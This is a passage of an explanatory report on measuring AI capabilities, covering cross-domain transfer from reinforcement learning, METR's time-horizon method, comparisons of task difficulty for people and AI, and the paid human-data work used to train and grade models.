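Training may also raise a model's score without giving it a new ability, by making it more likely to use methods it already had. After training, Qwen's success rate on AIME 2024 with one attempt rose from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems and the trained one 83%. By contrast, on BoxNet, a planning task on which the untrained model rarely succeeded, training raised the share solved in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

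### Which subjects help one another

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems. One copy was trained on mathematics, another on coding, and the third on questions from other fields that require both knowledge and reasoning. Across 16 benchmarks, training on mathematics or coding improved scores on the other, but did not reliably improve scores in law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge questions carried over to mathematics and coding better than it did between fields such as law and finance.

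The starting model had only 1.5 billion parameters and may have lacked the knowledge that legal and medical questions require, however well it reasoned. The team found the same pattern with a different training algorithm, with longer training and with another small model.

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 publicly available models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points on the subjects used in training and fell by 3.19 on the others. Some models changed much more, including a coding model that gained 30 points on coding and lost 23 on other subjects. Developers trained these models in many different ways, so the three controlled runs are better evidence about the cause.

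Cheng and colleagues found a similar link between mathematics and coding. When they added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training, its coding score on CodeContests rose from 23.6% to 30.2%, and its mathematics score on AIME 2024 rose more, from 33.1% to 46.2%. But its tool-use score ended about 10 points below the untrained model's.

Skill at logic and puzzles seems less tied to other skills. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on puzzles brought accuracy on a puzzle test to around 30%, but training on mathematics, science or logic made little or no difference. The researchers suspect that puzzles and logic were rare in the text the model first learned from.

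Transfer may be easier in the other direction. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on logic puzzles often improves mathematics scores. After training on one set of puzzles, a model scored 68.4% on a standard mathematics test, close to the 69.0% scored by a version that its developer had trained to follow instructions. But training on a single set of puzzles often lowered coding scores. If one ability governed all these subjects, training that raised it should help every subject. The two studies used different problems, so they can't establish on their own that transfer is easier in one direction.

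*REASONING GYM* (2025), a study of automatically generated reasoning tasks, found that training a model on games improved its scores by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a group of cognitive puzzles, even though it still did poorly at the games. The paper suggests that the games taught the model to work within constraints. But the training also rewarded answers in the right format, and the model learned the format first, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

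*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used stricter controls, training a model only on artificial logic problems. Supervised fine-tuning reached 97.3% on new problems of the same kind and reinforcement learning reached 90.3%, but the skill gained from supervised fine-tuning did not carry over to other reasoning tests. When the reinforcement learning rewards depended only on format or were random, scores on the logic problems stayed at 37% and 32%, close to the original 34%. Reinforcement learning therefore improved these scores only when the reward depended on correct answers. The supervised fine-tuning result also shows that a developer can raise one skill almost to its maximum without raising general ability, which is hard to reconcile with a strictly deep world.

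### Shared ability from earlier training

All these experiments began with models already trained on enormous amounts of text. They test whether adding a skill late in training improves other skills, but not where the correlations among the original skills came from. Ruan and colleagues' finding that more training compute raises a model family's scores across many subjects concerns that earlier stage. Early training could therefore produce a broad ability, as in the deep world, while later improvements remain more specific and each require separate work.

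Burnham proposes to test the deep explanation by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which would make transfer look rarer than it is.

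Epoch AI has since reported two results of roughly this kind. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, so developers probably didn't train them on it. Models also rebuild large software packages nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Both results are evidence for some general ability, at least on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI is less sure how far skills spread to tasks that are harder to check or further from the training data.

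## Whether the same tasks are hard for people and for AI

A scale that ranks AI models can also include people only if the tasks that people find hard are roughly the ones that AI systems find hard. Otherwise a model could rank above a skilled professional on one task and below the same professional on another, and "human level" would have no fixed place on the scale.

Researchers usually measure how hard a task is for people by how long it takes them. Time is easy to compare across a programming job and a legal letter, but it isn't quite the same as difficulty, so the ADeLe scales measure volume separately from ability.

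### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what a model can do in terms of how long tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks in software and AI research that take a person between about a second and 16 hours. People who knew the field but not the project attempted the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that limits the influence of a few very slow ones. METR estimated the length of about 24 tasks for which it had no successful attempt to time.

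As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, each model then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)))

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so the step from one hour to two matters as much as the step from four to eight. When the human time equals the horizon, the chance of success is 50%. The slope averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, which means that each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour would then have these chances:

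| Time a person needs | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The same model would reach 80% only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes, a fifth of its headline horizon.

This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time replacing difficulty. The method therefore assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, and a time horizon has a clear meaning only where that is true.

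METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in eight hours, because the people who set the times had no background in the project. Someone who knows the project well might need far less time for the same task, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't equal a day of an employee's work.

### Where length predicts difficulty

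METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a one-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds in computer use.

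Epoch AI gives an example from the same period. People solved about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, in a median of about 112 seconds, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. But AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Two tasks that take people the same time can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

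These scores are from 2025, and METR found that horizons in computer use were growing about as fast as those in software, only about two years behind. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the researchers had only overall scores for OSWorld and assumed the slope of 0.6 from METR's own tasks. Human times were often rough too. For one set of mathematics problems, a METR researcher timed himself.

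In some domains, task length hardly predicted difficulty for AI. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Video length is a poor guide to how long a person needs to answer, since a viewer can skip ahead. But METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with notes on how much of the video mattered, and found that the length of the relevant part had little or no effect either.

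METR suspects that a task's length matters when it adds steps that must all go right. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a task with 14 steps succeeds 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴) and one with 28 steps succeeds 24% of the time. A question about a long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one.

The link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 Turbo did worse on questions that took people longer, but the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well on these as on the quicker ones. Its remaining failures might come from mistakes in the answer key, because such mistakes would affect quick and slow questions alike.

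### The limits of timed tasks

A time horizon estimate can be precise only if the model fails many of the longer tasks, because those failures show where its chance of success falls to 50%. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January 2026. The long-run trend did not change, but the strongest models soon reached the top of the new set. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could say little about its upper limit.

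METR published another update in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, but METR has only estimated those times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), also a second-hand account, says, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

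The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Only the second result directly compares models with people. The first would mean more if we knew how often the staff would consider tests designed by people useful. Still, both results suggest that a task can be hard for AI for reasons that aren't reflected in how long it takes people.

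In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the timed tasks contrived and the people who set the times a very small, biased sample. METR itself had listed differences from real work: a program scores every answer, no task involves other agents, and few tasks severely penalize a single mistake. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that time horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark figures. If he is right, real work adds more difficulty for AI than for people, and ranking tasks by human time no longer shows which are harder for AI outside the test.

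### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

Researchers can check the link between human time and AI difficulty by estimating each separately. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, collected models' successes and failures on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter model, which gave each task a difficulty based only on which models had solved it, and then compared these difficulties with METR's human times:

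log(human time) = slope × difficulty + constant

The line explained 81% of the variance in the logarithm of human time, equivalent to a correlation of 0.90. For each additional unit of difficulty, tasks took people about 2.26 times as long. If a task takes a person ten minutes, one that is three units harder should take 10 × 2.26³, or about 115 minutes.

The team then used the line to predict human times on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, its predictions fitted engineers' estimates better than guesses by Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 did. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, the predictions explained 45% of the variance, and 92% of them were between half and twice the recorded time. But Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model solved, because they couldn't estimate its difficulty reliably. This rule would exclude any challenge that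 people solve quickly and every model fails, which would be the clearest evidence against a shared scale.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker link. The researchers used public results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets, including school science, arithmetic and competition mathematics. They estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model and checked the estimates on newer models, which did worse on the questions rated harder, as expected. They then compared the estimates with several measures of how hard the questions are for people.

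| Human measure | Dataset | Rank correlation with difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.56 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.49 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH (competition mathematics) | −0.08 |
| Length of the answer | MMLU-Pro (exams in many subjects) | −0.28 |

The two positive correlations in the table are the highest the team found. Most others, including those for school grade, were close to zero. *RIDE* (2025) reports an intermediate rank correlation of 0.34 between people's difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and the difficulty estimated from 35 models' answers.

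BRIDGE and the study by Kordi and colleagues measured different things, although their results seem to contradict each other. BRIDGE used the time people had taken, while Kordi and colleagues used substitutes for human difficulty, such as the length of the answer and the age of the pupils a question was meant for. But a long answer can be easy to write, and a question for older pupils may test a fact that appears many times in a language model's training data. The substitutes also don't consistently agree with one another, so they can't all be good measures of what people find hard.

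The range of tasks also differs. METR's tasks run from a second to 16 hours, while the questions in a single exam probably all take people between a few seconds and some minutes. This alone can weaken a correlation. Suppose human time explains 0.81 of a total variance of 1 in difficulty for AI, and other causes explain 0.19. If an exam had only a tenth of the variation in (log) human time and just as much variation from other causes, human time would explain

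0.081 / (0.081 + 0.19) = 30%

The time people need for a task could therefore predict a model's success well when tasks range from ten minutes to ten hours, but still be a poor guide to which of two exam questions the model will miss. Testing whether range explains the whole disagreement would require timing people on the exam questions that Kordi and colleagues used.

Kordi and colleagues also found that doing well on hard questions doesn't guarantee doing well on easy ones. They sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty and trained models on one group at a time. The models improved most on groups similar in difficulty to the one they were trained on. On BIG-Bench Hard, the set of reasoning and language problems that Kearns analysed, training on the hardest questions lowered scores on the easy ones. If a single scale described skill, we would normally expect a model that has learnt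 harder material to manage the easier material too.

### Thousands of workplace tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) examined task length across a much wider range of work. They took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, keeping those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, without being told that the answers came from AI.

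The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Raters used a scale from 1 to 9 and gave an answer 7 or higher if a manager would accept it without edits. By that standard, the models succeeded 60% of the time. They matched an average worker in 50% of cases and did better in 27%. Raters also estimated how long each task would take a person, and the median estimate was 2.75 hours.

Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) by 0.27. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data in the same way, the drop was 1.08. METR's own average slope is 0.6 per doubling of length, or about 2.0 for a tenfold increase. Pooling weak and strong models may explain why 1.08 is lower than 2.0, because one curve drawn through all the models is flatter than the curve for each.

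The table shows how much the slope matters for an invented model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

| Drop in log-odds for a tenfold increase in length | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (workplace tasks) | 66% | 60% | 53% | 47% |
| 1.08 (METR's data, as re-analysed) | 82% | 60% | 34% | 15% |
| 2.0 (METR's average slope) | 92% | 60% | 17% | 3% |

A time horizon means little on a curve as flat as the one in the top row. With time in minutes, the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all 41 models crosses 50% at about 6,000 minutes, which would give the group, including some models from 2023, a horizon of 100 hours. The curve's slope is 0.27 per tenfold increase in time, or 0.08 per doubling. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if most models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success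 rates because a tiny improvement on a nearly flat curve greatly lengthens the horizon.

Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons why their curve was flatter than METR's. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data changed its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. The curves for individual models were also flat, with few exceptions, so pooling the models wasn't the main cause. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks mostly have one correct result and theirs often have many acceptable ones.

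Subject matter alone can't explain it, because the slope for computing and mathematical occupations, the family closest to METR's tasks, was 0.29, almost the same as overall. The slope was steepest for personal care and service, at 0.39, and in about half of the 22 job families it was too close to zero to distinguish from zero. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, 50%, although their average length was close to that of all tasks.

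The study's format may be a better explanation. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and each answer was a text of at most 700 words. Models didn't have to open files, use software or recover from their own mistakes over many hours, which is where they fail on METR's long tasks. A person may spend most of a ten-hour task gathering information that the study put in the prompt. Raters may also overlook mistakes in answers about complicated work more often than a program that runs finished code does. If so, the true curve is steeper than the measured one.

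On either reading, the length of a workplace task is a weak predictor of whether a model's written answer will satisfy someone who does the job. This didn't change as models improved, since frontier models from 2025 did better than earlier ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, with slopes of 0.28 and 0.27.

### People as rows in the score matrix

All these comparisons concern the tasks, which are the columns of the score matrix. A more direct approach is to add people to the rows and see whether one ability can rank both people and AI systems.

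CAIMIRA (2024) was an early attempt to compare what people and AI find hard. It used a version of item response theory with several abilities to analyse more than 300,000 quiz answers from 155 people and about 70 AI systems. People did better on questions that required working out what an indirect clue referred to, while the strongest language models did better on questions that asked for a specific fact. Those models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are now old, so the size of the gaps is out of date. But few later comparisons have so many answers from both people and AI to the same kind of questions.

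The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to cover many more abilities with its four-axis version of Epoch AI's index, published in September 2026. It added nine human tiers to the matrix, including average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, top performers and committees of experts. Its researchers had first tried to put everyone on one axis, but this worked only when they left out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

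Those benchmarks include ARC-AGI and VPCT, which consist of abstract and visual puzzles. Most people score close to 100% on them and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. An invented example with two skills shows how separate axes can reproduce both orders. The formula is

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) / (1 + exp(difficulty − weighted sum of skills))

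where the floor is the score from guessing. Suppose the puzzle test depends only on puzzle skill and has no floor, the science exam depends only on science skill and has four options per question, and both have a difficulty of 0.

| Test-taker | Puzzle skill | Science skill | Puzzle test | Science exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | −1 | 88% | 45% |
| Model | −1 | 2 | 27% | 91% |

Such gaps are large in the lab's science data. On GPQA Diamond, skilled generalists scored 22%, which is slightly below chance, while domain experts scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. On a multiple-choice chemistry test, domain experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Every model on the science axis since 2023 ranks above all the human tiers. The lab takes this as a sign that scores on such tests depend more on recall across a whole field than on the ability to do research. This is plausible,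 since few chemists know every branch of chemistry.

### Assumptions that hold the four axes in place

Only 6% of the cells in the lab's matrix have a score, and the model must estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. With so few scores, many combinations of abilities and loadings fit equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated fits produced two different sets of axes.

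Ordinary people have mostly taken the easy tests and experts the hard ones, so the data alone can't establish how the human tiers rank. The researchers therefore imposed an order. For example, domain experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee must be at least as good as any of its members. But this rule also prevents the fit from revealing any skill at which experts are worse than generalists.

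With this rule alone, the runs still disagreed about the axes. The researchers then added a milder assumption, that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the previous one, by more if more time has passed. A release can still be rated worse than the previous one if its scores are poor enough. With both in place, all ten runs produced the same four axes. When only three axes were used, the runs disagreed again.

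These assumptions improved the model's predictions of individual scores that had been hidden from it. On the study's measure, it beat the version without them by 107 points (±18) and the single-axis index by about 1,000 (±33). This is strong evidence that one axis is too few once the matrix includes people, though it doesn't confirm that these four are the right ones.

The weighted sum in the formula also can't represent bottleneck skills, because a strong skill can always make up for a weak one. The researchers tried a version in which a task needs all its skills at once, but the fit never converged. A compromise between the two versions converged only under heavy restrictions and predicted worse. There were too few scores to rule out bottlenecks in real tasks.

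### Where the human tiers belong

All ten runs produced the same axes, but six gave one set of positions for people and four gave another. Both sets fit the scores equally well.

| Axis | Best models as of August 2026, in six runs | In the other four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | around skilled generalists, below experts | below average people |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks with tools) | around skilled generalists | close to passing every human tier |
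| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every human tier | almost unchanged |

People's lead over AI on the fourth axis, older question-answering tests, is an artefact. The eight benchmarks that define this axis most clearly have no scores from models released after mid-2024, and many of the models tested had already scored around 90%.

The runs differ most on agentic work. In the four runs, the human tiers are an average of 2.71 units lower on that axis than in the six, and 18 older or small AI models also move. The frontier models hardly move. Whether AI has matched a skilled person at agentic work therefore depends mainly on how good people are at it, and the lab had only a handful of human results from which to estimate that.

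The same uncertainty applies to the dates at which AI would overtake people. In the six runs, the best models would match domain experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and surpass committees of experts on agentic work by mid-2027, if recent rates continue. In the other four, models would soon be ahead of every human tier on agentic work. The 95% intervals extend several years past these dates, and much further for agentic work. To reduce the uncertainty, the lab proposes testing more people, especially on the long agentic tasks.

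## What the work of training and grading AI reveals

AI developers pay people for labels, comparisons, grading rules and demonstrations to train and test AI when they can't get this material from the web or from their own models. The human-data work they buy may therefore show which tasks are still hard for AI, including many that no benchmark covers.

### What the workers do

Labelling is the oldest kind of AI training work. la diaria's *El costo oculto de la IA en Camerún* (2026) describes a student in Yaoundé, Cameroon, who works on Remotasks, a platform owned by the US data company Scale AI. He outlines and labels each pedestrian, car and traffic sign in pictures of American and European streets. The work takes ordinary eyesight and some care. Developers use the labelled pictures to train vision systems, such as those in self-driving cars, to apply the same labels.

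Chatbot work often involves comparing answers. On Outlier, another Scale AI platform, a worker reads a conversation, rates two models' answers to the same request, chooses the better one and explains why. A Spanish mathematician in La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* often has to write the request too, and at least one of the two answers must contain an error. He then checks whether each answer follows the instructions, is factually correct and has a suitable tone and format.

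As Dzieza and Field (2025), in *Feeding the machine*, explain, such ratings train a second model to predict what people will like. In the usual method, this reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answer A's score is 1 higher than answer B's, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, and if it is 2 higher, the chance is 88%. This is the Rasch formula, with the rival answer's score in place of a question's difficulty. The chatbot then writes new answers, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind that the reward model scores highly.

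Other workers write demonstrations, or examples of work done well. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by Josh Dzieza, follows a writer called Katya who joined several hundred people on a project for the data company Mercor. They wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

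A list of this kind is called a rubric. OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench, has nearly 50,000 criteria. One of its questions concerns an unresponsive neighbour. An answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. A developer can use a rubric to grade any number of new answers, either to test a model or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Workers told Dzieza and Field that refining one rubric can take 10 hours or more. People in the industry said that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours.

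Rubrics also score what a model does in a practice environment, such as a copy of a food-delivery app or a company's sales software. The model clicks and types by trial and error until it meets the criteria. According to PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*, the data company Handshake AI has used 3,000 to 4,000 contractors to build simulated tasks for more than 400 job titles, including soil scientist and commercial pilot.

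Robots need demonstrations of movement. A medical student in Nigeria straps a phone to his forehead and films himself making his bed, slowly and with his hands in view. He does this for Micro1, a company that sells the footage to robotics firms. The television station KEYT reports that Micro1 gives its workers a list of tasks, such as cooking and gardening, and expects at least 10 hours of video a week.

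### From street images to specialists

The large image collections behind the machine-learning advances of the early 2010s depended on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where thousands of people labelled pictures of cats and dogs for pennies. Self-driving cars then created demand for street images, which Scale AI met through Remotasks. For *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), Posada interviewed 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela. Pay there was as low as 50 cents an hour, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026). Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), reporting on an essay by Posada in the magazine *Rest of World*, describes a former computing teacher who made just over $2 on his first day.

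ChatGPT's success shifted demand towards ratings of chatbot answers. Surge AI, a rival of Scale AI, paid around $30 an hour for this work. As chatbots improved, judging their answers took more knowledge. For example, only someone with medical training can reliably tell good medical advice from bad. In early 2024, Scale AI asked Mercor, then a recruitment company, for 1,200 software engineers.

Developers also changed how they trained models. Reinforcement learning had worked well for code, which a program can check, but no program can decide whether a legal brief is good. So developers began paying professionals to write rubrics for their own fields. The rise of specialists therefore may not mean that models had outgrown simpler work, because developers may have needed specialists for the new training method anyway.

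There are no good statistics on total spending. Dzieza and Field report rough industry estimates of more than $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg put Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in late 2025 and at $20 billion a year later, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

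*Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Mercor pays its experts about $2 million a day at an average of $86 an hour, or about 23,000 hours of work a day. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* relays rates at the top of the market, which Bloomberg found in recruiters' advertisements.

| Work | Reported pay | Source |
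|---|---|---|
| Tagging street images, Cameroon | under €1 for four hours | la diaria |
| Tagalog-language work, Philippines | up to $7.50 an hour | Infobae |
| Swahili-language work, Tanzania | up to $12.50 an hour | Infobae |
| Filming chores, Nigeria | $15 an hour | PYMNTS |
| Financial models by former investment bankers | $150 an hour | PYMNTS |
| Assessing AI answers, US doctors | up to $180 an hour | Infobae |
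| Training models, civil rights attorneys | up to $400 an hour | PYMNTS |

Many of these figures are advertised maximums, and actual earnings can be much lower. La Nación reports a study of 35 European workers on Outlier who earned an average of €1,214 a month, ranging from barely €100 to over €4,000. Outlier says it has more than 900,000 registered experts and has paid out over $600 million in total. That averages roughly $670 per person, so many of them must have done little or no work.

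### Whether purchases climb a ladder

If skill were a single scale, with tasks in the same order of difficulty for AI as for people, developers would stop paying for work at each level once models had mastered it. They would shift from buying work that almost anyone can do to buying work from specialists, and the easy work would disappear in every field. If skills are separate, models could match an expert at one task and still fail at another that any adult can do, so developers would keep buying easy work alongside expert work.

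The shift to specialists fits the ladder. Cardiologists on Outlier now invent complicated heart cases, review AI-written reports and rank the AI's answers. Experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform.

But easy work still exists. The student in Yaoundé was still outlining cars in 2026. Mercor, which advertises up to $150 an hour for finance experts, also pays a woman with a background in news and marketing to watch videos, describe what happens in them and rate AI-generated ones. After Mercor cancelled Katya's project, it offered her work judging whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used the right tone, often in conversations with people who seemed to be practising their English. Edwin Chen, who founded Surge AI, told Dzieza and Field that the new kinds of training data are "almost complementary to each other" and that demand for all of them keeps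 rising.

A request from the mattress company Eight Sleep is clearer evidence, because existing models had already struggled with the task. The company wanted its beds to detect snoring, so a data company had more than 50,000 people label snores. Chores are another clear case. Robots can learn acrobatics in simulation but not how to grasp and move ordinary objects, because simulations model the physics of those tasks poorly. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easiest is often hardest for machines.

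These purchases could still fit the ladder if they serve different systems, because a household robot may stand on a lower rung than a chatbot. That explains the snores, chores and street images, but it explains the video and tone ratings less well, since those probably train the same kinds of general-purpose models as the expert work. Without figures for each kind of work over time, we also can't rule out that the easy work is shrinking as a share of the total.

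The purchases are therefore evidence that tasks don't have the same order of difficulty for people and AI. They provide little evidence about whether AI models rank in a single order, because all chatbots might be weak at the same tasks that people find easy.

Rising spending on human data is harder to interpret. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Dzieza and Field that if models were becoming truly general, they would need less human data as their performance rose. Instead, developers are spending more than ever, often on data for very specific uses. Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, says that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius", which is consistent with the contingent explanation of correlated scores. Foody has an interest in this view because his company sells the data. Spending could also rise if skills carried over well, because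 each rubric would improve a model at many tasks and be worth more to its buyer.

### What else buyers may be paying for

A developer may buy a rubric because it needs an agreed standard, even if its model already has the skill. For example, a model might write some excellent legal briefs and some mediocre ones. Reinforcement learning can't make the excellent ones more common until someone defines what makes a brief excellent, so the developer pays a lawyer for that definition. Even a definition may not be enough, because professionals often have to balance conflicting aims. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, says that reinforcement learning needs a single measure of success and is poor at finding solutions when several values conflict.

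Buyers may also want information that a model has never seen. Suppose a company advertises for a physician who knows primary care in Rwanda. The model may reason about symptoms as well as the physician does, but lack information about which drugs a rural clinic stocks or when its nurses refer a patient to hospital. Paying for those facts would reveal a gap in the model's training text rather than in its medical skill.

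This explanation partly fits filmed chores, since the web holds far more text than first-person video of hands at work. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes a studio in India where trainers film housework in mock apartments. The studio changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours of filming to give clients more variety, so the buyers evidently want new surroundings rather than better housework. A person who can make a bed in one room can make it in another. If robots need new footage for every kind of room, they have narrow skills as well as too little data. Micro1's head of robotics data says that factories, shops and hospitals will each need their own recordings because the movements differ.

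Hospitals and makers of medical devices have little room for error, so they may sometimes pay for a doctor's judgement because they want someone to be accountable, even when a model is usually right. Accountability explains less of the demand for training work, since workers such as Katya don't know which company's model they are training and take no responsibility for how anyone uses it.

Commercial value affects what developers buy in every field. Data companies told Dzieza and Field that demand is greatest for work that is both valuable and easy to check, with software engineering first, then finance and consulting. Law is popular, but its results are harder to verify. Developers may not buy data for a skill that models lack if few customers would pay for that skill. They may also keep buying easy work after most of its benefit has gone if the labour is very cheap. An hour of a US doctor's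 time can cost several hundred times as much as an hour of the Cameroonian student's, so a developer might buy the student's labels even if they improved its system only slightly.

Pay is also a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. A designer who labelled videos for Meta made $21 an hour until the project ended, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client that cut the time allowed for each task while the number of workers tripled. Such changes reflect workers' weak bargaining position.

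A developer could tell some of these motives apart by giving the model the rubric and the local facts, then testing it again. If the model still failed, the expert would be supplying a skill it lacked, which purchases alone can't show.

### The "no last mile" model

Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Last Mile* that human-data work would continue even if models had every skill, because an AI system's surroundings keep changing. A new version of a model can make an old rubric unreliable, users can bring new kinds of request, and a company or a legislature can change what counts as a good answer. They call the resulting loss of usefulness "drift".

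In their economic model, some people produce ordinary goods and services, and others produce human data. The data adds to a stock of AI capability, and part of that stock goes out of date every year:

next year's stock = (1 − drift) × this year's stock + new human data

A larger stock makes everyone in ordinary work more productive. If the stock grows by 1%, productivity rises by about γ%. Workers move between the two sectors until the wages are equal, and the share of all labour in human-data work then settles at

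share = γ × drift / (γ × drift + (1 − α) × (r + drift))

where α is capital's share in production and r is the rate at which people discount future gains.

The midpoints of the ranges that Ansari and colleagues chose are γ = 0.05, drift = 0.165, α = 0.365 and r = 0.04. With these values, the numerator is 0.05 × 0.165 = 0.00825, and the other term in the denominator is 0.635 × 0.205 = 0.130. The share of workers doing human-data work would be 0.00825 / 0.138, or about 6%, which is about 6 million people in an economy with 100 million workers.

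Ansari and colleagues drew 200,000 sets of values at random from their ranges. The mean share was 5.85%, and 95% of the results lay between 2.6% and 9.3%. They describe this as a long-run share of 5 to 7%, which is narrower than the spread of their results. The ranges are also assumptions. When one value in the formula changes and the others stay at their midpoints, the range for γ has the most influence on the share.

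| Value changed | Low end of its range | Midpoint | High end of its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ (0.02 to 0.08) | 2.5% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| Drift (0.08 to 0.25) | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.4% |

Ansari and colleagues say they deliberately chose low values for γ, and they treat the result as a lower bound. But they have not measured γ for human-data work, so the 6% illustrates how the model behaves and is not a forecast.

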